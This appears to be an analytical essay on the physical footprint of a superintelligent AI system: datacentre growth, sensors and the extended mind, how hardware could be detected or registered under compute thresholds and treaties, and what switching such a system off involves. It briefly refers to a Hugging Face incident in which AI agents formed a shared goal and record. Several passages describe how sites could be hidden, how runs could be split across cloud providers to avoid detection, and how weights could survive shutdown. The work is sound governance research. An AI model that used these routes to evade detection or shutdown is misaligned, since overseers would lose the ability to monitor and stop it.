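Datacentres have grown even though a given ability needs less hardware every year. Summit, the American government supercomputer that opened in 2018, drew about 13 MW. Colossus, which the company xAI built in Memphis, needed around 300 MW by March 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, as the largest AI datacentre in operation, at about 946 MW.

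*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while their power use doubled every year. At those rates, performance grew 2.5-fold a year but performance per watt grew only 1.25-fold, so most of the growth came from building bigger machines. Growth from Colossus to Colossus 2 was slightly faster than a doubling each year.

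Companies have mostly used better algorithms to get more from their hardware rather than to buy less of it. If a developer's hardware becomes 2.5 times as powerful in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, it can train a model as if it had 7.5 times as much computing power as before. A competitor that used the efficiency gain to cut its electricity bill would soon have a weaker model. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores 8 points higher than GPT-5.

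Running the models also takes more computing power. Epoch AI found that reasoning models' answers were getting five times longer each year, which could easily cancel out a threefold saving per token. More people and companies are using the models, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Experiments also took up most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, more than running its models for customers or final training runs.

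Boaz Barak's essay *All Watched Over* attributes the trend towards bigger, less distributed AI to scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the resources that go into it. He is right about the strongest systems, but scaling laws describe what more resources achieve with a given method. A better method can achieve the same with less, as Gemma 2 did a year after GPT-4.

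### A fixed ability and the strongest system

Over time, a given ability fits on smaller machines, while the strongest system of the day remains large. This has already happened for many everyday tasks. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) reports that models small enough for local hardware can handle most queries, and that sending only the hard ones to a datacentre saves 60 to 80% of energy, computation and cost. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) makes a similar case for personal assistants, citing a 4-billion-parameter model that does about as well as DeepSeek's R1, which is 170 times its size, on benchmarks for finding information and using tools. But it also reports that small models remain well behind in open-ended scientific reasoning and in tasks that need deep knowledge of the world, both of which a superintelligence would need.

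Whether a superintelligence would stay large depends on how the word is defined. If it means a system that outperforms the best humans, the ability required is fixed, because that standard doesn't rise when AI improves. The first such system would probably be one of the largest of its time, unless Byrnes is right that a much more efficient kind of algorithm exists. Later systems with the same ability would need less hardware.

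How long it would take to fit a superintelligence on a single card is very uncertain. Suppose the first one had 72 trillion parameters, like the model in Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW network. It would have to become about 1,700 times smaller to fit on a 32-gigabyte card, which would take about three years at the elevenfold yearly rate that Xiao and colleagues found. If training became only three times more efficient each year, and developers kept to 20 training tokens per parameter, it would take about 14 years. Under that rule, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the model would shrink only 1.7-fold a year. It might never fit if expert knowledge of every field takes up more than 32 gigabytes.

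The lag of 6 to 12 months is a poor guide to how fast a superintelligent system could be shrunk, even though it is the best measurement so far. It depends on companies publishing weights and on small models learning from the output of large ones, and the owner of a superintelligent system might allow neither. However, a system that could do AI research better than people might find ways to shrink itself much faster than people would.

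If superintelligence instead means being ahead of every other system, it will probably stay large, since anyone who finds a better algorithm can also run it on a bigger machine. A superintelligence made up of many copies would probably stay large too. Shrinking the model reduces the hardware each copy needs, but if the system's ability comes from the number of copies, it would still need a lot of hardware in total. If the model became ten times smaller, an owner with a large site could run ten times as many copies.

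## Whether sensors are part of the system

The sizes calculated so far include only the chips that train or run a model. Some writers think that a superintelligence would also include the world's cameras, phones and scientific instruments as well as its computers, and that it would therefore make little sense to ask which building it was in.

### From smart rooms to "Digital Gaia"

In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), the computer scientist Mark Weiser proposed putting hundreds of small connected computers in every room, so ordinary that people would stop noticing them. He called this ubiquitous computing and compared it with the history of the electric motor. A factory once had a single engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. Later each machine got its own motor, and by 1991 a typical car had 22.

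Weiser wrote that his network needed no revolution in artificial intelligence, because a computer that can merely detect who is in the room can already forward a phone call or keep a diary. His comparison with electric motors leaves out that, although the motors spread, most of their electricity still came from large power stations. Similarly, a phone today can pass a hard question to a datacentre.

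The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". If networking reached the processors embedded in everyday objects, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". His notes for *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* describe a world in which every object can identify and locate itself and communicate with its neighbours. By 2008 he was calling this the Digital Gaia scenario, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* summarises as a network of embedded microprocessors that becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, called it a "clearcut, credible path".

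Vinge didn't explain in these texts how the objects would start thinking together. Connecting many devices doesn't by itself give them a common goal or a shared record, which the agents in the Hugging Face incident had to create for themselves. His scenario could also come about if somebody deliberately ran an AI system across all those devices. Whether that would work depends on what the devices can compute and how much data they can send.

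### What very small sensors can do

In the late 1990s a group at Berkeley began to design "smart dust", sensors the size of a grain of sand. In *Next Century Challenges* (1999), Kahn, Katz and Pister described particles, or motes, that would each contain sensors, a processor, a transmitter and a power supply. In *Smart Dust* (2001), Brett Warneke and colleagues worked out an energy budget for a mote of one cubic millimetre. Indoors, a solar cell would collect about a thousandth of a joule per day. They expected a measurement or a transmitted bit to use about a billionth of a joule, and one processor instruction less than a thousandth of that, so it made sense to process data on the mote and send less of it.

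The prototype mote had a volume of 63 cubic millimetres. It saved energy by sending data with light reflected from a base station. Motes of this type couldn't communicate with each other, so the system still depended on a central station.

Much smaller machines exist now. The University of Michigan's *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks* (2025) describes swimming robots that measure 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres. They can sense temperature to within a third of a degree and change course in response. The onboard computer runs on 75 nanowatts, supplied by solar panels that take up most of the robot.

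If an instruction takes a picojoule, as Warneke and colleagues hoped, 75 nanowatts is enough for 75,000 instructions per second. About 1.3 billion such robots would match Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, on a total of 100 watts. They would fill four litres but would have to spread over at least 80 square metres to catch enough light. But the robots send their temperature readings by wiggling, and a radio in 2001 needed several milliwatts, tens of thousands of times the power each robot has. With so little communication between them, a billion processors could not work together as a brain.

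Making sensors smaller changes what a system can observe much more than where it can compute. Small, cheap sensors can go inside a machine, a crop or a blood sample, and people may never notice them. The smallest ones have the least energy for computing and communicating, so they depend most on larger machines nearby.

### A million cameras

Cameras produce far more data than thermometers. One uncompressed image at 1080p, the resolution of an ordinary high-definition television, takes up about 6 megabytes. At 30 images per second, a camera produces 1.5 gigabits per second, and a million cameras produce 1.5 petabits per second.

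| What each camera sends | One camera | A million cameras | Compared with the MAREA cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video | 1.5 gigabits per second | 1.5 petabits per second | 7.5 times its capacity |
| Ordinary compressed video | about 4 megabits per second | 4 terabits per second | 2% |
| A 10-byte label for each image | 2.4 kilobits per second | 2.4 gigabits per second | 0.001% |

The datacentre's own network could carry even the uncompressed video. The chips at a 100 MW site can together send about 18,000 terabytes per second to other racks, a hundred times what the cameras produce. Getting the video to the site is harder but possible, since it would take up a quarter of one link in Epoch AI's 10 GW network. The worst bottleneck is at the camera's end, where a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second is 25 times too slow for a single uncompressed camera.

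Some processing therefore has to happen at or near the camera. Ordinary video compression counts as such processing, and it shrinks the data nearly 400-fold before any AI model is involved. One fibre cable could then easily carry the video from a million cameras.

Analysing the video is much more demanding than transmitting it. Suppose a model the size of Mistral's Large 4 processes one image per second from each camera, at 250 tokens per image. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that takes 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 65,000 H100s at the speed Meta achieved in training Llama 3. Processing all 30 images per second would take about 2 million H100s, over six times as many as the largest site had at the end of 2025.

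Most of this effort would go on empty corridors and parked cars, so any sensible design would put a small filter in front of the large model. An operator with good network connections could run the filter in the datacentre. Moravec estimates that the retina's work takes only about a billion instructions per second, so even allowing for the camera's higher resolution and frame rate, a handful of H100s might do this for a million cameras. Energy is a stronger reason than computing capacity to put the filter in the sensor.

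### Sending a bit or computing on it

Image sensors usually send their pixels to a separate processor over a short cable or circuit track. *SnapPix* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sending one byte this way takes about 300 times as much energy as a one-byte multiplication and addition. Wireless transmission takes at least ten times as much energy as the wired link. *Real-Time Gaze Tracking with Event-Driven Eye Segmentation* (2022) uses a ratio of 800 instead of 300 for the wired link. A rough model of phone hardware in *Stagioni* (2020) gives over 3 nanojoules for moving a pixel between chips and a few tenths of a nanojoule for capturing it.

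Sending data within a stacked chip takes far less energy than sending it off the chip. *CamJ* (2023) gives about 1 picojoule per byte between a sensor and a processor stacked beneath it, and 100 picojoules per byte to send data off the chip. A camera that sends all its data off the chip therefore uses about 19 milliwatts by wire and perhaps 190 by radio. A battery of one cubic millimetre, which stores about a joule, would last 53 seconds by wire and 5 by radio.

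These amounts are trivial for a datacentre operator. At this rate, sending uncompressed video from a million cameras by radio would take about 190 kilowatts, as much as one Vera Rubin rack. Saving energy is a strong reason to process data near the sensor for glasses, satellites and dust-sized sensors, but a weak one for a camera plugged into the wall.

Zhou, Masum and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Learned Representation Compression for Distributed In-Sensor Vision*, tested how far such processing can go. They trained a small network to run on a chip attached to the image sensor and summarise each image for a second processor. In the most extreme version, the summary was only 64 bits, 18,816 times less data than the original image of about 150 kilobytes. The second processor classified the image by comparing this summary with stored patterns.

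Across three tasks, including hand and eye tracking, the designs by Zhou and colleagues used only 2 to 4.5 times less energy in total. Sending less data doesn't reduce the energy needed to capture the image, and the small network uses energy too. The saving is partly a projection, because it combines measurements on a programmable chip with simulations of the sensor and of a future 7 nm version. Lin and colleagues report that converting light levels into digital numbers accounts for about two-thirds of an image sensor's energy on average. Their design merges 16 frames into one before this conversion and used up to 15.4 times less energy than existing systems.

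Processing in the sensor can also waste energy. In *Real-Time Gaze Tracking with Event-Driven Eye Segmentation*, it saved no energy if the sensor's circuits used much older technology than the main processor's, but it cut transmission energy by 65.6% when both used a 7 nm process.

Compression also limits what a system can find out later, which matters more for a superintelligence than for a pair of glasses. If a camera sends only 64 bits chosen for one task, nobody can later recover the colour of a car from them. To notice things no one had thought to look for, a system would need to keep more of the image or be able to send the camera new instructions.

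### Where the thinking happens today

Some devices already run fairly capable models themselves. In 2025 Figure, an American robot maker, announced a system called Helix for its humanoid robots. It uses two models, both running on the robot. One, with 7 billion parameters, interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and the other, with 80 million, adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. The faster model has 5 milliseconds per adjustment, so a datacentre more than 500 km away could not replace it, even if the computation took no time.

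Apple's 2025 models include one with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the phone and a larger one that runs on the company's servers. *Intelligence per Watt* describes a similar arrangement, in which small local models answer most questions and pass the hard ones to larger models.

Mobile networks may also become sensors. The International Telecommunication Union's 2023 framework for 6G, the next generation of these networks, includes using radio signals to locate and track objects, even those that carry no device. A mast that did this would give the system another kind of input.

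In these examples, whether a device is part of the system depends on which computations it performs. A phone that runs a language model does some of the reasoning, and if many phones did so as part of one project, the system would be spread across them. A mast that reports a lorry's position does no reasoning. The camera chip of Zhou and colleagues is between the two, though much closer to the mast, because it turns an image into a summary but does not decide what to do next.

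### What a system loses with a sensor

One way to tell whether a component is part of what does the thinking is to see whether the thinking stops when it fails. By this test, a chip that holds part of every layer of a model counts, but a camera doesn't. If the chip fails, that copy of the model stops in the middle of a sentence, whereas a system that loses one of a million cameras loses only one view, and a neighbouring camera may have much the same one.

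Losing all the cameras at once would be more serious, but the damage would depend on the work. A system proving a theorem would carry on. One directing traffic would be useless within seconds, and one forecasting an epidemic would gradually become less accurate as its information went out of date. All three would keep their weights and their ability to reason, and could resume any interrupted work once somebody reconnected the cameras.

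People need little input to do intellectual work. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour produces around 10. Reading takes in only 28 to 45 bits per second. At the upper figure, someone who read for ten hours a day for 20 years would take in about 1.5 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can deliver in two minutes. People who can't see or hear can be outstanding mathematicians, so a superintelligence might manage most intellectual work with text alone.

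The figure of 10 bits per second is contested, and it may leave out some of what the body contributes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. A typist's choice of key counts, for example, but pressing the key slightly harder doesn't. Much of the complexity of behaviour can be in the body, in lower-level control and in feedback from the senses. This is the best argument for counting sensors as part of the system. A robot that can no longer feel an egg in its hand may have the same model as before, but it has lost the skill of picking up eggs, because that skill depended on constant correction by touch.

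Experimental science is a harder case than mathematics. Reasoning alone cannot reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, so a system without instruments would eventually run out of new evidence. It could still ask people to run the experiments and type in the results, which would make it slower but no less intelligent.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include objects outside the body. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so its contents are among his beliefs. They argued that a process that would count as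 thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

"The Extended Mind" counts something a person uses as part of the mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can get at the information easily and trusts it without checking. Many networked sensors could meet these conditions for an AI system. Vinge's 2005 talk contains the slogan "Reality should be its own database", and a system that worked this way wouldn't need to remember whether a door was open, because it would get that information from the lock, as Otto consults his notebook.

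Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A thermometer can affect what a doctor believes without doing any of the thinking. This objection seems stronger for sensors than for Otto's notebook, because the notebook stores what he has already learned, while a thermometer only supplies new information.

Being replaceable does not rule out a sensor as part of the system. A more common argument treats sensors as mere instruments because the owner can replace them, but that reasoning would also exclude the datacentre. Operators of large sites regularly replace failed chips, and nobody concludes that the model was running somewhere else.

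Vinge suggested in 1993 that minds might one day tell self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. This test works well inside a datacentre, where a chip exchanges 3 terabytes per second with others in its rack, about 6 million times what a compressed video feed needs. Elsewhere it gives the strange result that a security camera would be more a part of the system than a second copy of the model working on the same problem. Two copies that exchange text at 100 tokens per second need only 3 kilobits per second, less than a thousandth of what the video needs.

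A camera could be part of an AI system in the way an eye is part of a person, but the system could keep reasoning without it, as a person can think with both eyes shut. Sensors should be counted when working out everything the system can observe or affect, but most can be left out when working out where it reasons. The exceptions are sensors with enough computing power to run a model of their own.

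### Can the centre be smaller?

Good filters at the sensors can greatly reduce the amount of central hardware needed. If cameras passed on only one in a thousand of the images in the earlier example, the large model would need about 65 H100s instead of 65,000. Some of the work would move to the cameras. If each camera used one extra watt to choose its images, a million of them would use a megawatt, about a fiftieth of what 65,000 H100s draw at 700 watts each.

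Sensors save much less space in the model itself. Large 4's weights take up 1.05 terabytes whether the system uses one camera or a million. Reading the lock's sensor means the system doesn't have to store whether the door is open, but the weights never contained that fact, because training ended before anybody opened the door. The weights hold mostly general knowledge and skill, such as how locks work and why an open door might matter, which a sensor can't supply.

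Looking things up could still help a small machine like the one Byrnes describes, which would have to fit its knowledge into 100 gigabytes or less. It could leave out maps, prices and the weather, and check them when needed, but it would then know less than a larger machine if somebody cut it off from its networks. An owner might also prefer to add cameras rather than use fewer chips. If the system looked at only one image in a thousand, the 65,000 H100s that could watch a million cameras could watch a billion.

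## How outsiders could find such a system

Anyone looking for a superintelligent system would mostly be looking for chips. Its weights could be on any disk and its sensors almost anywhere, but the chips that train or run it use electricity, give off heat, take up room, cost money and need people to install them. All these signs are harder to detect when there is less hardware.

Watching only the largest data centre wouldn't be enough to find such a system. At the end of 2025, the largest sites, such as Anthropic's at New Carlisle, each had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, under 2% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count.

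### What a large site looks like from outside

Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. A site like that needs heavy transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. The electricity company also sees a load that hardly changes between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night.

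A large, steady load doesn't prove much on its own. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that smelters, paper mills and chip factories run around the clock too. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW.

The cooling equipment is more distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 MW of heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's account of smaller sites.

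| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | a 12-metre container |

The 10 MW figure comes largely from one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for datacentres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one open study can't show how small a site intelligence agencies could find.

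More efficient chips will also make sites harder to spot, because the same computing power will need less electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chips' performance per watt. At that rate, computing power that takes 10 MW now would take 1.5 MW in four years, and the building might pass for a hospital. Even at 1.25-fold a year, the rate for whole AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, the same computing power would take about 4 MW.

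Chip purchases leave records, however efficient the chips are. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Investigators can start from these few suppliers and follow the chips to their buyers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. (This count is later than, and different from, the world total of 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025.) Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

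Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, though. Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. Smuggled chips are even harder to track. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

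A large site needs builders, cooling technicians, equipment suppliers and AI researchers, and any of them might tell outsiders about it. A smaller site employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

An owner who wants to hide a site can weaken most of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would struggle to find a well-secured underwater datacentre. The purchase records at least set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace most of the remaining chips too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. This limit is weak, since a million chips would be roughly three times as many as the largest site had at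 the end of 2025.

### The signs that each form leaves

One large site would be the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI datacentres are, and that locating any others could take days or weeks. But from above, a site training a superintelligent system would look the same as one making advertising videos. Baker and colleagues suggest that measurements of power draw might distinguish training from inference, but outsiders would need access to them.

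Spreading a very large system over many datacentres does little to hide it. Each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical network would draw at least 300 MW, thirty times the 10 MW at which satellites can usually find a datacentre. The owner of a 10 GW network would need over a thousand sites to keep each one below 10 MW, and would still have to buy millions of chips.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, even across several sites, so governments could follow their chip purchases. Companies that rent out chips know which customers use a lot of them, and laying fast fibre between sites takes large construction projects.

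A network of volunteers has no large building and no single buyer, but it has to recruit. The groups that trained INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B recruited openly and published reports on their results. A secret network would have to find its members some other way, and any of them could reveal it.

A population of copies is harder to recognise, because it can run on the same rented chips as everyone else's work. A thousand copies of Mistral's Large 4, at eight chips each, would need 8,000 chips, but the chips wouldn't all have to be in one building. The traffic between the copies wouldn't stand out either, since it would be mostly text. The best evidence would probably be cloud companies' records of who rents their chips and how many.

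Outsiders might also notice what the copies achieved. Baker and colleagues mention economic, scientific or military effects as possible signs of secret AI use. A small firm that suddenly made discoveries in a dozen unrelated fields would attract attention, but by then its system would have been working for some time.

A small machine leaves almost no sign outside its room. One of today's racks draws about as much power as a mid-sized business, and a gaming PC draws less than a kettle. Outsiders would also have many machines to check. Byrnes noted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that NVIDIA had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs.

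For systems like today's language models, the best time to look is during training. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once training ends, investigators may have to look for a single server, or for a file on a disk that draws no power.

### Laws that count operations

Lawmakers have based their thresholds on training runs rather than buildings. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful models, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), a 2023 American executive order required developers to register models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The government later rescinded the order.

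The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3 would take about 18 days to reach the European threshold and six months to reach the Californian one. The number of operations is the same whether those chips are in one hall or on three continents, so the rule is hard to escape by moving hardware around. But regulators can't observe that number from outside. They depend on the developer to report it, or on knowing where the chips are and how they have been used.

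Counting only training compute also misses part of what makes a system powerful, because an owner could go from a hundred copies of a model to a million without adding to the training total. Aguirre proposes a second limit, on the speed at which a system runs, and gives 10²⁰ FLOP/s as an example. About 100,000 H100s running at full speed would reach that limit, so it would apply to a large population of copies but not to a small machine.

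Distillation causes a different problem, because a small model can learn from a much larger one with little training of its own. Aguirre would add the large model's training to the small model's total. This seems sensible, but regulators could do it only if they knew which model the small one had learned from.

### A register of clusters

Scher and colleagues propose tracking the hardware. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and they want to stop anyone from building it until it can be built safely. Under their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

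Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, including the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because of how long such a cluster would take to reach their thresholds. At half its maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, it would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. That many H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would own them by accident.

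They admit enforcing the limit would be hard. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those of 10,000 relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Under their timetable, authorities would therefore register clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100, but would not finish with the smallest until the second year. Satellites would help with the largest sites. Sales records, inspections, payments to owners who hand over chips and monitoring of the black market would matter more for small ones.

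The number of places to check also grows quickly. Scher and colleagues cite the inspection of over 700 nuclear facilities as a precedent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 datacentres above 0.1 MW, the power of about 100 H100s. Many of those have no AI chips, but inspectors might not know which until they looked.

The register's main weakness is that it lists only what owners declare or investigators find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into tracking new chips, monitoring known facilities and finding hidden ones, and conclude that the search for hidden facilities fails first as the size limit falls. New chips come from a few factories that inspectors can watch, and inspectors can cut the power to a known facility if they distrust what it is doing. Neither measure helps with chips hidden before the treaty began.

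Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so these old chips would still matter even when newer ones vastly outnumber them. That is right if the concern is a system of some fixed ability, but an ageing secret stockpile matters much less if the concern is who has the strongest system.

The proposal would also be intrusive. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though they consider an uncontrolled race to superintelligence more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

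### Training across many owners

Compute rules are easiest to apply when one company owns the chips. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) use "distributed training" for a run that one organisation coordinates across several sites, and "decentralised training" for a run in which many people contribute chips and no organisation is in charge. People often confuse the two.

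The first mainly helps large companies get around power shortages, and regulators can still contact the company responsible. In the second, there may be nobody clearly responsible for the model, and the network's members may live under different laws. Kryś and colleagues note that no training network was fully decentralised when they wrote, although some groups were aiming for it.

They also warn about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. Detecting this would require the companies to share information about their customers. Kryś and colleagues think work on checking customers and monitoring what rented chips do is moving too slowly. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise concludes that spread-out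 training could exceed existing thresholds, but that chip tracking, whistleblowing and inspections could restore oversight.

Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes where a developer can put its chips but not how many it needs, so they expect export controls on chips to remain useful. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt any method the volunteers invent.

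The volunteers' networks are still small. In December 2025 the largest active one that Epoch AI found, Templar, ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, some 300 times less than a leading datacentre. At that speed it would take about four months to reach the European threshold and three and a half years to reach the Californian one. Epoch AI concludes that rules aimed at big datacentres can reliably cover only models too large for such projects to train.

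Reinforcement learning might change this, because it needs fewer exchanges between sites and so less of the fibre that makes large networks visible. Ege Erdil, whose calculations on tightly connected sites appear above, told Transformer that researchers don't yet understand it as well as the older kind of training.

### How thresholds wear away

Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today, which is the Californian threshold, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years the same ability takes 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a few weeks later it falls below the European threshold. After four years it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

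The amount of hardware needed shrinks too. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 10,000 H100s would need about four months for the original run. Four years later, around 120 could do it in the same time. The run would then fit in a space not much bigger than a shipping container, instead of needing a 10 MW site that satellites can usually find.

How long a hundredfold reduction takes depends heavily on the yearly rate. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. The reduction takes just over a year at 60-fold, but nearly eight years at 1.8-fold, the low end of the range that Anson Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023.

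Regulators can lower a threshold as methods improve, but each reduction brings more people under it. Scher and colleagues calculate that the cluster size at which monitoring begins would also have to fall threefold a year to keep the same control over AI abilities. Their own limit of 16 H100-equivalents would then drop below a single H100 within three years. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

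For this reason they also want to restrict research that makes AI more capable or training more efficient. Such restrictions are much harder to justify than a register of expensive machines, because they affect what scientists may study and publish. But without them, a limit on hardware would gain only a few years. Barnett likewise thinks controls on computing power would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

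A fixed threshold would still be useful for watching the leading developers, who use more computation each year and would stay well above it. But it can't keep a given ability from other people for long.

### Tens of thousands of possible builders

Byrnes expects detection to be hopeless much sooner. If he is right that someone will discover a brain-like kind of AI that trains on about one consumer GPU, developers won't need years of gradual improvement to get below the thresholds. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that the actors able to train a superintelligence from scratch "will probably number in the tens of thousands" around the world. He thinks governments would be only slightly better off if they knew where every giant datacentre was and what code it ran.

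But his conclusion depends on a discovery nobody has made. If superintelligence comes from language models, or from anything else that needs as much hardware, the set of possible builders is closer to Heim and Pilz's dozen companies.

Another reply is that the first versions might still need a large cluster, though Byrnes doubts it. If they did, outsiders would have some time to find them, but perhaps not enough to agree on what to do.

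A third possibility is to track people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading AI systems, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to be practical. They concede that their proposed treaty might fail if a new method needed far less hardware.

Byrnes thinks that regulation of researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results is too unlikely to be worth discussing. If the last step to superintelligence takes at most 30 person-years, as he expects, ten people could complete it in three years, and they might not look dangerous until near the end. So watching researchers would help most if the important work took place in large, well-known laboratories, which are also the easiest to find by other means.

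### Registers, location checks and inspectors in 2026

Most of these measures were still proposals in the second half of 2026. In August Barnett urged governments to identify existing stocks of chips, make companies report their hardware and act against smuggling. He also suggested limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them access through cloud companies instead, which would keep chips in fewer places. The number of AI chips in smaller countries was growing quickly, and he warned that if chips spread widely, this might be practically impossible to reverse.

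Checking chips' locations could make a register much more reliable. One way would be to time a chip's reply to a coded message from a known server. If the chip proves its identity by replying within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 500 km away by fibre, because the signal has to travel both ways. Barnett wants new chips to carry tamper-resistant location checks that are always on, and to stop working if they can't confirm where they are.

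Chips already in use are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that these chips had no location-tracking firmware (the basic software built into a device), and that owners could decline an update that added it. Scher's group thought it might take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret. Nine months later, Barnett reported that work on monitoring what chips do still needed to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

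Efforts to encourage people to report violations had made more progress. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reports that the United States Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people for reporting breaches of the export controls on AI chips and let them do so anonymously. The Act would not cover unauthorised training runs.

Outside evaluators have worked inside a leading company at least once, when METR made a short visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to investigate it. One of Barnett's suggestions is to station inspectors at companies permanently, as the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. These inspectors could find out what a known site was computing, which satellites can't show, but they would need other people's help to find an undeclared site.

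## Whether it could be switched off

Finding a system doesn't stop it, and "switching it off" can mean any of four acts:

- stopping a running copy, which an operator does by ending the program;
- cutting a site's power or its network connection;
- deleting every stored set of the weights;
- preventing a restart, whether by the owner, a thief or another copy of the system.

Operators routinely shut down running copies of a model, but the weights stay on the disk. Cutting the power is cruder and more reliable because it stops every program at the site, including any the operator doesn't know about, but someone also has to turn off the batteries and backup generators. If the operator cuts only the network, the copies keep running but can't send anything out.

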